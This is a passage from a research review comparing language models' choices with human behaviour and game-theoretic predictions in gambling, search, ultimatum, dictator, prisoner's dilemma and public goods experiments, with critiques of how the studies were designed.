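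This result doesn't rule out satisficing. The two good decks have the same average payoff, so someone who settles for the first good deck earns as much as someone who keeps looking for the best. A third good deck with a higher payoff would have made the test more informative.

The second test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, requires matching cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people, and the other four models did better. The best strategy is to keep the current rule after "correct" and switch after "incorrect", so relying on the latest feedback, which lost the models so many points in Horowitz and Plonsky's last task, is close to ideal here. When the models made mistakes, all except DeepSeek-R1 mostly kept using an old rule, whereas people made more random errors.

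In the third test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, subjects saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed the color of the box that hid a coin, and bet between 5 and 95 per cent of their points. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than people, GPT-4o scored about the same, and Gemini scored lower. Li and colleagues consider it optimal to always bet 95 per cent on the more common color, because this gives the highest expected score. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close, betting around 90 per cent whatever the odds.

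But the highest average is not always the best goal in this game. With six red boxes and four blue, betting 95 per cent on red raises the average score by 19 per cent a round, but a wrong guess loses nearly everything. A player who kept making that bet would almost certainly end up with very little, while a few lucky players would raise the average. Of the five permitted bets, 25 per cent makes a typical player's score grow fastest over many rounds, and people bet about that much at those odds. Their lower scores in this test are therefore weak evidence that they were less rational.

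More recent models can also settle on an option too quickly. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. When the options were equally good, the models almost always started with the one labeled X and rarely switched after a loss. At low randomness settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after 3 per cent of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. They also almost never switched after a win, so they followed only the "win-stay" half of the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. A satisficer with a low aspiration level could behave this way, but so could a model that repeats its first answer.

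Models differ in how well they explore. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but the reasoning model o1 was an exception. *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models* (Albert and Billinger, 2024) repeated a human search experiment with model agents and found that they searched much as people had.

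### Gathering evidence and deciding when to stop

Reasoning seems to help models interpret evidence more than it helps them gather it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four buttons. One lit up red on 90 per cent of presses and the others on 50 per cent. After two to 15 presses, the player had to name the unusual button. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, were each right in about 61 per cent of games, compared with 67.8 per cent for an optimal player.

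Guiomar and colleagues separated losses caused by pressing uninformative buttons from losses caused by misreading the results. Extended reasoning reduced losses from misreading by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor button choices by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models interpreted their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. The experiment fixed the number of presses, so it does not show when people or models would have stopped.

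*Late but Valuable* (2026) studied stopping with 1,200 problems in which the best final decision was known exactly. The test model made the best decision in only 74 of them without thinking first and in 668 after thinking, which reduced its average loss from 0.268 to 0.057. Most of its mistakes without thinking were the 767 cases in which it asked to continue when it should have rejected the option, and these added almost no loss. The larger losses came mainly from the 265 cases in which it continued when it should have accepted. The model's main problem was therefore searching for too long, which a satisficer would do only if its aspiration level were too high.

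Other models stop searching early whether or not they have found something good enough. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) had models search a knowledge base and judge whether the results were useful. Qwen2.5-7B stopped after a single useless result. Giving Qwen3-8B permission to stop made it stop earlier regardless of what it had found, and stating a search budget led models to stop when the budget ran out. Qwen3-8B was still able to act on its judgments, because it sensibly switched to a backup search tool after the first useless result.

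The closest economic experiment is the job search in *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), in which models accepted or rejected job offers one at a time. Cook and colleagues used these choices to estimate patience, since a patient job seeker has more reason to wait for a better offer. The choices were harder to reconcile with stable preferences than those in simpler tasks where models divided money. The method also assumes that the model maximizes. A satisficer that took the first offer to meet a target wage would also receive a patience score, even if the target had nothing to do with the value of waiting.

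Varying how much a player gets for refusing an offer helps show where its acceptance threshold comes from. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) varied this amount in a bargaining game with 12 models. Only one model had a threshold equal to that amount. Three had no threshold at all, and one of these accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games, so it was neither maximizing its payoff nor satisficing in any useful sense.

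### Equal splits, midpoints and early stopping

None of these experiments measured a language model's aspiration level and then checked whether the model took the first option that met it and passed up better ones. Claims that models satisfice therefore rely almost entirely on indirect evidence.

An equal split of money can be a sign of satisficing. Cook and colleagues criticize earlier bargaining research for not considering that a model "may simply be satisficing" when it offers a fair share. This is possible, but a model with a preference for equality or one that repeats a familiar answer would make the same offer. Spending half a budget on each good is just as ambiguous, because this rule exactly maximizes one particular utility function.

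Midpoint answers have the same problem. Cook and colleagues cite research in which models preferred moderate options even when extreme ones were better. A satisficer would do this only if it considered the moderate option first or if the extreme one failed to meet some requirement.

Setting a low price can also look like satisficing. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models and people set the minimum price for an auction. The models' prices leveled off at between 20 and 26 once there were more than four bidders, while people's prices rose to nearly 40 with ten bidders. The paper concludes that the models' prices favored making a sale over profit. But in the standard textbook auction, where each bidder has an independent private value for the item, the most profitable minimum price does not depend on the number of bidders. If those assumptions hold here, people were wrong to raise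 the price as the number of bidders grew.

Early evidence can influence a search too much even when no aspiration level is involved. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), placing a document that supported a wrong answer first in the search results made nearly all the models in that experiment more likely to adopt the answer. The order had little detectable effect when the models received all the documents in full at the start. When searching, the models may have settled for the first plausible answer, or the first document may have steered their later searches.

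*MExAS* (2026) asked three of the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to find everything relevant to a question in a large collection of documents. All three did much worse than when they received the relevant documents directly. As with earlier models, it is unclear whether they stopped once they had enough for a reasonable answer or kept looking and missed the rest.

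## Fairness and self-interest in ultimatum and dictator games

Self-interest is the only one of the four meanings of "rational" that requires a second person to test. Economists usually test it with two games. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the player with the money (the proposer) offers a share to the stranger (the responder), who can accept or reject it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything.

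### The equilibrium and what people do

A dictator who cares only about money gives nothing. The ultimatum game takes one more step, because the proposer has to predict the response. Game theorists solve it by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. Suppose the players are dividing $10 in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, because the alternative is nothing, and accepts any larger offer for the same reason. The proposer can foresee this and so offers $1 and keeps $9. (An offer of $0 leaves the responder indifferent, so it might fail.)

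This solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best one available at every point where they might have to move. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing plans alone, so any split is possible. If the responder plans to reject everything below $5, for example, the proposer can do no better than offer $5. Subgame perfection rules out this plan because a responder who faced an offer of $1 would give up $1 by rejecting it.

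*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarizes decades of experiments in which human proposers offered around 40 per cent of the total on average and responders often rejected offers below 20 per cent. Human dictators give about 28 per cent on average, according to a review cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). The difference suggests that proposers are partly generous and partly afraid of rejection.

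### How rejecting money can maximize utility

A responder who turns down $2 has not necessarily made a mistake. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. If x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's, then:

utility = x − α × (y − x) when the other player gets more

utility = x − β × (x − y) when the other player gets less

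Here α measures envy and β measures guilt. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

A responder with an α of 0.8 rejects an offer of $2 out of $10. Accepting would leave the proposer $6 ahead and give the responder a utility of 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8, while rejecting gives both players nothing, which has a utility of 0. The same responder accepts an offer of $4, which has a utility of 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. The lowest acceptable offer out of $10 is 10α / (1 + 2α), or between $2.73 and $3.33 for the typical human values of α. This responder maximizes a single utility function, and the only test of rationality it fails is self-interest.

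Guilt can likewise make a dictator generous. Giving away $1 narrows the gap between the players by $2, so it raises the dictator's utility only if β is above 0.5. A dictator with this utility function therefore gives either nothing or exactly half, except at a β of exactly 0.5, where every gift up to half is equally good. Giving more than half is never worthwhile, because it costs money and creates envy. Inequality aversion can explain equal splits but not the offers of 60 or 90 per cent that some language models make.

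### The best offer to a real person

Even a purely selfish proposer should not make the equilibrium offer to someone who might reject it. The acceptance rates in this table are invented, but they follow the human pattern:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 25% | $2.25 |
| $2 | $8 | 45% | $3.60 |
| $3 | $7 | 70% | $4.90 |
| $4 | $6 | 90% | $5.40 |
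| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $6 | $4 | 100% | $4.00 |

The equilibrium offer of $1 earns the proposer less than half as much on average as an offer of $4. Raising the offer from $3 to $4 reduces what the proposer keeps by a seventh but increases the chance of acceptance by more than a quarter. Raising it again to $5 reduces what the proposer keeps by a sixth and increases the chance of acceptance by only a ninth, so the proposer earns less on average. A low offer is therefore evidence of payoff maximization only if the responder is likely to accept it, and an offer above half makes sense only if the responder might refuse half.

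### Six models with different stakes and opponents

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied both the money and the players. They gave six models stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. They asked each version 50 times, after starting with 100, and every answer had to include a rationale. In a separate set of prompts, they asked for the smallest share that a responder should accept. The averages below are percentages of the total:

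| Model | Offer | Change in offer when stakes rise tenfold | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | +5.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1 | −5.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −9.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −13.2 | 36.3 |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the equilibrium in both roles, and the stakes had no detectable effect on its answers. Four other models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. People did the same in an experiment in northeast India that Polachek and colleagues describe, where the largest stake was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Gemma's average offer rose instead, because it advised human proposers to give away a larger share as the amount grew. The regression estimates imply that it advised a person facing an AI to offer almost nothing at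 $10 but more than 80 per cent at $10,000.

The identity of the players often mattered more than the stakes. With $10 to divide, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92 per cent when playing for itself, but told a human proposer to offer an AI only about 20 per cent. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.2 were also less generous on average with a person's money than with their own. Four models offered more when the responder was a person, which makes sense if people are more likely to reject a low offer. DeepSeek offered people 27 percentage points more, while Gemma offered them about 24 points less.

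As responders, most of the models would accept much less than people do. Mistral's minimum was usually an even split. Llama 3.2's minimum was also at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, in which case the minimum was very low. These minimums are the models' answers about what a responder should accept, and none of the models had to turn down an actual offer.

### The payoff forgone

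Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers lost. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25 per cent, so a proposer can earn at most 75 per cent from a person. A proposer who offers 50 per cent therefore loses a third of that, and one who offers 10 per cent is rejected and loses all of it. For AI responders, they replaced the 25 per cent threshold with the average minimum that the same model had given for that situation.

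By this measure, the models lost money by offering either too much or too little. Llama 3.3 70B gave away too much when it played for itself against an AI, forgoing 96 per cent of the possible payoff. GPT-5 mini, the model that best matched the textbook prediction, forwent only 8 per cent in the same situation. It forwent about 60 per cent against people, for whom that prediction is wrong, because many of its offers were below the assumed 25 per cent threshold.

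Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models do not try to maximize their expected payoff. Some of the figures exaggerate the losses, though, because the method treats any offer below the stated minimum as a certain rejection. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing an AI, its estimated loss was 96 per cent because its average offer, which the regressions put at about 0.7 per cent, fell just below its stated minimum of about 0.8 per cent.

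The 25 per cent cutoff for people is also only an assumption, and people may be stricter with machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. Participants judged dictator game splits less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, and considered it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which responders demanded more from a language model. If this is typical, an AI proposer needs to offer more than a human one to earn the same amount.

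### ChatGPT against tens of thousands of people

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early comparison, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each model played every role in six games 30 times. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games on a teaching platform.

GPT-4 split the money evenly every time, both as dictator and as proposer. As a responder with $100 at stake, it would most often accept as little as $1, which fewer than a fifth of people were willing to do, though it sometimes demanded $50. It would usually accept $1 when told to play as a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when told to play as a legislator.

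Mei and colleagues then looked for a utility function that would explain all the games together. They used a weighted average:

utility = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A selfish player has a b of 1, meaning that only their own payoff counts. The best fit was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people, so the models acted as if they were maximizing the average of the two players' payoffs. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 weighted the payoffs in a similarly equal way when it divided points with a stranger.

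The dictator game provides no evidence for this estimate. When b is 0.5, every way of dividing $100 has a utility of 50, so any choice fits this value. The evidence has to come from games in which the players' choices change the total payoff. Mei and colleagues partly addressed this by also fitting a version that uses the square roots of the payoffs. In that version, an even split is the best choice at b = 0.5, and this value again fitted the models' choices best.

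The ultimatum game was the only game in which the best-fitting b was 1, which means pure self-interest. GPT-4 also earned more than people in this game and less in all the others. Offering half is profitable against people who reject low offers, and a selfish responder accepts $1. An even split that looks altruistic in the dictator game is therefore close to selfish play in the ultimatum game.

### Generous givers and undemanding responders

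Later experiments found the same combination of generous giving and low demands. Wang and colleagues tested four models. As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave more than people did, and as responders, every model except DeepSeek would accept less than people would. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to ultimatum games and found more guilt (β) and less envy (α) in the models than in people. Corazzini and colleagues estimated a β of 0.54 and an α of 0.45 for Gemma-7B, whereas α is normally larger than β in people.

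These estimates are rough. Gemma-7B accepted nearly any positive offer, and a responder who accepts $1 out of $10 has an α of at most 0.125. The estimate is higher, probably because it includes games with smaller totals, where $1 is a much larger share and accepting it reveals less about envy. The guilt estimate is rough for a different reason. It is based on the size of ultimatum offers, and proposers can also offer more to avoid rejection.

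Someone who wants to maximize the players' total payoff would also accept low offers, since rejection destroys all the money, and would have no objection to giving half. Human responders are willing to destroy money to punish unfairness, and most of these models are much less willing. But when Tak and colleagues steered models toward sadness or disgust, most of them rejected more offers.

### How much depends on the exact wording

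Einwiller and colleagues tested how stable this generosity is. They gave eight models a dictator game with ten neutral versions of the instructions, asking each version ten times. They then separately varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message), the amount, and the unit.

Most models usually kept half the money, whatever the wording. When they split it unevenly, they tended to give away more than they kept. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, while Qwen2.5-7B was the most inclined to keep it. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The much longer system prompts used by the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini.

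Claude 3 Haiku's choices barely varied with any of the changes, but Gemini's varied widely. Gemini gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin," although they are the same currency. It also became more generous as the amount rose, whereas people usually give a smaller share of larger amounts. Each model classified its own written answers, so some of the variation could come from misclassification. Some other units, such as liters of water and kilograms of rice, changed what the players were dividing, so different splits across those units were not necessarily inconsistent.

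Changing the model's role can have an even larger effect. When Cook and colleagues asked Llama 4 Scout to advise "Player A" in a dictator game, it recommended giving almost nothing. When they told it to be Player A, it gave about 45 per cent. Two versions of Mistral Small also went from almost nothing to almost half when the prompt made them Player A but was otherwise similar. Araujo and Uhlig found a similar gap between playing and advising in Llama 3.3 70B.

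Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader could offer a buyer a discount but would receive the full price if the buyer refused, so offering no discount earned the most. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. The payoffs had the same structure as before, but a discount for an institutional buyer is not a gift to another person, so people would probably give less in this version too. The result shows that the models' generosity depends on recognizing a situation that calls for sharing, which is reasonable for other-regarding preferences.

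### Why a model would offer more than half

Training on human text explains models' even splits well, because people often split money equally and write a great deal about fairness, but it is a poor explanation for offers of 60 or 90 per cent, which people rarely make. Araujo and Uhlig also looked for signs that models were copying published results and concluded that copying played little or no role. Cook and colleagues, by contrast, found that models often referred to the academic literature, and they think the currency disguise worked partly by steering models away from it. But a model following that literature would offer 40 or 50 per cent, not 90.

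Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training rewards politeness so heavily that some models give away too much. This would fit the gap between playing and advising, because a helpful assistant should be careful with its user's money but has little reason to keep money for itself. Yadav, Lan and colleagues propose a related explanation for a different result in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025). They told six models to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game of up to five rounds. The models nearly always picked a strategy that matched their role, but the greedy and selfless ones got less extreme splits than expected. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences had moderated them. If so, the training pulled selfless models back toward an even split, whereas to produce offers of 90 per cent it would have to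 push models away from one.

None of these experiments compared the same model before and after post-training, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The explanation also has to account for GPT-5 mini, which went through post-training and made the lowest offers of the six models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 46.4 per cent as a dictator. It gave 49.1 per cent when told to be generous and 22.1 per cent when told to be selfish. The researchers derived a steering pattern from the difference in the model's internal activity under these two instructions, then applied it to a neutral prompt. Adding the pattern moved gifts toward an even split, and subtracting it moved them toward zero. The steering barely changed the model's answers to numerical puzzles.

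Adding the same pattern in the ultimatum game also raised both the model's offers and the minimum offer it would accept. Politeness or pure altruism should have lowered that minimum, so the pattern looks more like a norm of fair division. This evidence comes from one small model, and it helps explain why models give half but not why some give more.

The most direct explanation for the very high offers is that the models misjudged the risk of rejection. In many of the rationales that Araujo and Uhlig collected, the models treated rejection as the main danger and a larger offer as insurance against it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to be sure of getting something. Araujo and Uhlig's revised abstract gives this explanation more weight, attributing the seemingly altruistic offers to acceptance risk. Guarding against rejection is sensible, but these models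 offered far more than that required. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI nearly everything, even though the minimum it would accept as a responder averaged only 10 per cent. The required answer format put the rationales before the amounts, so the rationales could have influenced the offers.

Some models' answers show a clear misunderstanding of the rules. In the version of the dictator game that Cook and colleagues used, a dictator whose gift was refused kept everything, so refusal was not a risk. Yet Phi 4's explanation for giving 40 per cent was that such offers are commonly accepted. Gemma 3 made the payoff-maximizing choice of giving nothing, but its explanation also wrongly treated refusal as a risk, describing the choice as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing.

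Polachek and colleagues tested for this kind of confusion by giving ten models both games. A proposer who fears rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Five models did, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators, when nobody could reject their decision. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure of strategic reasoning, but the instructions may be partly responsible. The ultimatum version included a long argument, unnecessary in the dictator version, that a responder who wants money will accept any positive offer. A model that believed this argument had less reason to be generous in the ultimatum game.

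A simpler error could also be responsible for some of the highest offers. Araujo and Uhlig's prompts asked how to "distribute" the whole sum between the players, but the answer form used "distribute" for the other player's share alone. A model that put its own share in the wrong field would appear extremely generous. Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers whose two amounts did not add up to the total, but swapped amounts would still pass this check. Mistral's rationale shows that at least one of the lopsided offers was intentional. To show how many of the others were intentional, researchers could ask the models to state what each player would receive, and then whether they would accept the same offer themselves.

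## Cooperation and strategic reasoning in games

In the ultimatum and dictator games, the players meet once. When people deal with each other repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's last move, so a selfish choice now may cost money later. Economists study this with cooperation games, in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each player can gain by not doing so.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

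In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version that Affonso gave to language models, a player's points depend on both choices:

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 2 points more if the partner cooperates and 1 point more if the partner defects. A payoff maximizer who plays once therefore defects, whatever the partner does. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two payoff maximizers earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

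The public goods game has the same conflict in a larger group. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, including among players who put nothing in:

payoff = tokens kept + (multiplier × total contributions) / number of players

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven players 20 tokens each and multiplied contributions to a shared pot by 1.6. Each token contributed is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but returns only about 0.23 to the contributor, so a payoff maximizer contributes nothing. Each player ends the round with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

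### Why a known last round matters

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma does not lead two payoff maximizers to cooperate if they know when it will end. In round 10 of a ten-round game, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 10 regardless, cooperating in round 9 cannot be rewarded with later cooperation, so they defect in round 9 too. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so they defect throughout and earn 10 points each, compared with 30 each if they had always cooperated.

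This argument assumes that each player is certain the other is a payoff maximizer who reasons the same way. Many partners are not. A well-known strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The table shows the total points that three plans would earn over ten rounds:

| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a partner who always cooperates | Against a partner who always defects |
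|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Play tit-for-tat, but defect in round 10 | 32 | 32 | 9 |

Compared with constant defection, starting with cooperation loses only 1 point against a partner who always defects and gains 18 against tit-for-tat. In 1982, the economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed that even a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player can make it rational for selfish players to cooperate until near the end. So although constant defection is the equilibrium when both players are known to maximize their own payoffs, it can score poorly against anyone else.

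Backward induction also requires a known last round. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds without being told how many there would be, and they cooperated about 90 per cent of the time through the last round. The paper's first version compared this with the prediction of constant defection. A later version withdrew the comparison because players can't reason backward from a last round they don't know.

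### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games, coordination games and cooperation games, in 51,906 trials. He told the models the number of rounds.

The models resembled one another in some of these games. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores for strategic depth, which come from games such as the beauty contest, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso describes this as convergence on competitive rationality, but models can also resemble one another by making the same mistakes. In addition, one of the five games behind the depth score seems to be faulty. As the supplement describes it, two players each request between $11 and $20, and both get what they asked for if the requests total $20 or less. The smallest possible total is $22, so this never happens and the lower request always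 wins. Payoff maximizers would therefore request $11, not the $15 that Affonso gives as the equilibrium.

Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The human rate of about 37 per cent for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas is near the middle of this range, but the models' rates pool ten different games, including three public goods games. These are the percentages for seven of the models:

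| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
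| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most of these models cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, so their overall cooperation rates depend heavily on their partners, which differed between models. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another as well as scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, while nine leading models played only the scripts, once per combination. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time, 32 points less than Opus 4.6. But its partners had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72 per cent for Opus's partners. If both models had faced cooperation half the time and responded to cooperation and defection at their measured rates, the gap would have been about 12 points. Opus's partners cooperated partly because Opus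 did, so this calculation probably overcorrects. GPT-5 Nano's partners don't explain its low rate, since it almost never cooperated even after they did.

Cooperation also moved in opposite directions across successive models from OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for version 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for version 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for version 3. The newest large models in the experiment did not follow these trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

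### The last round

Models that otherwise look similar behave differently in the final round. Affonso identifies three patterns. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in round 10, whereas people usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of repeated dilemmas. The Gemini 3 models cooperated for nine rounds and then always defected in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly defected from the start.

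Affonso calls the Gemini pattern strategic exploitation, and it earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, the most of the three plans. GPT-5 Nano's play is closest to the backward induction prediction, but a player who always defects earns only 14 points against tit-for-tat. The Claude models' cooperation in round 10 cannot increase their payoff, because it is the last round. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, though he acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction.

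Some models evidently don't change their play when a game is about to end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested older open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on a ten-round public goods game. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but they carried on as before when the prompt announced the final round. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on, while these models' contributions stayed level or rose.

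### Reasoning models that gave less

Reasoning models came closer to the payoff maximizer when choosing between gambles. In a one-shot cooperation game, the same change would mean more defection, and experiments from 2025 found this in several models. In Li and Shirado (2025), *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, four pairs of models played each game once, with 100 trials per game. Players in the public goods game were in groups of four and could contribute everything or nothing, and the experimenter doubled the pot. These percentages of answers were cooperative:

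| Models without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Claude's rates barely fell, and this pair best isolates the effect of reasoning because it compares the same model with reasoning off and on. In similar pairs in Affonso's data, turning on thinking changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. The large drops in the other pairs may therefore come partly from differences in training, not just from thinking before answering.

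Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o itself reason in steps, and with 15 steps its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. Reasoning alone may not have caused the drop. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and in the published example the last one includes ensuring self-interest, so the model may have been following that instruction.

They then had groups of four play ten rounds, without telling them the number in advance. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less over time when it played with o1. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50.

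### Paying to reward or punish

People often keep contributions up by punishing those who don't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let models do the same over 15 rounds. In each round, the seven players chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Spending one token could either give another player one token or take three away. Counting a separate 20 tokens for sanctions, each player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The human contribution comes from the original experiment:

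| Players | Contribution out of 20 | Payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
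| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |

All four conversational models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. But only o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode more often than not, contributing five tokens or fewer in 69 and 51 per cent of cases respectively. At high reasoning, o3-mini free-rode in 30 per cent of cases, while at low and medium reasoning it usually gave a fixed amount, around half its tokens.

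Contributions explain only part of the difference in payoffs. A reward moves one token from one player to another, so the group loses nothing, but a punishment destroys four tokens. GPT-4o never punished anyone, and its payoff was almost exactly what its contributions would produce without sanctions. At high reasoning, o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens a round but earned only 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed. That result comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's, while the other models had five runs each.

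### Generous and extortionate partners

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a different impression of newer reasoning models. In this October 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and were lenient about defection. Extortionate partners cooperated just often enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating, while ensuring it never came out ahead. Each partner also had a stated reputation and a virtual face that reacted to the results.

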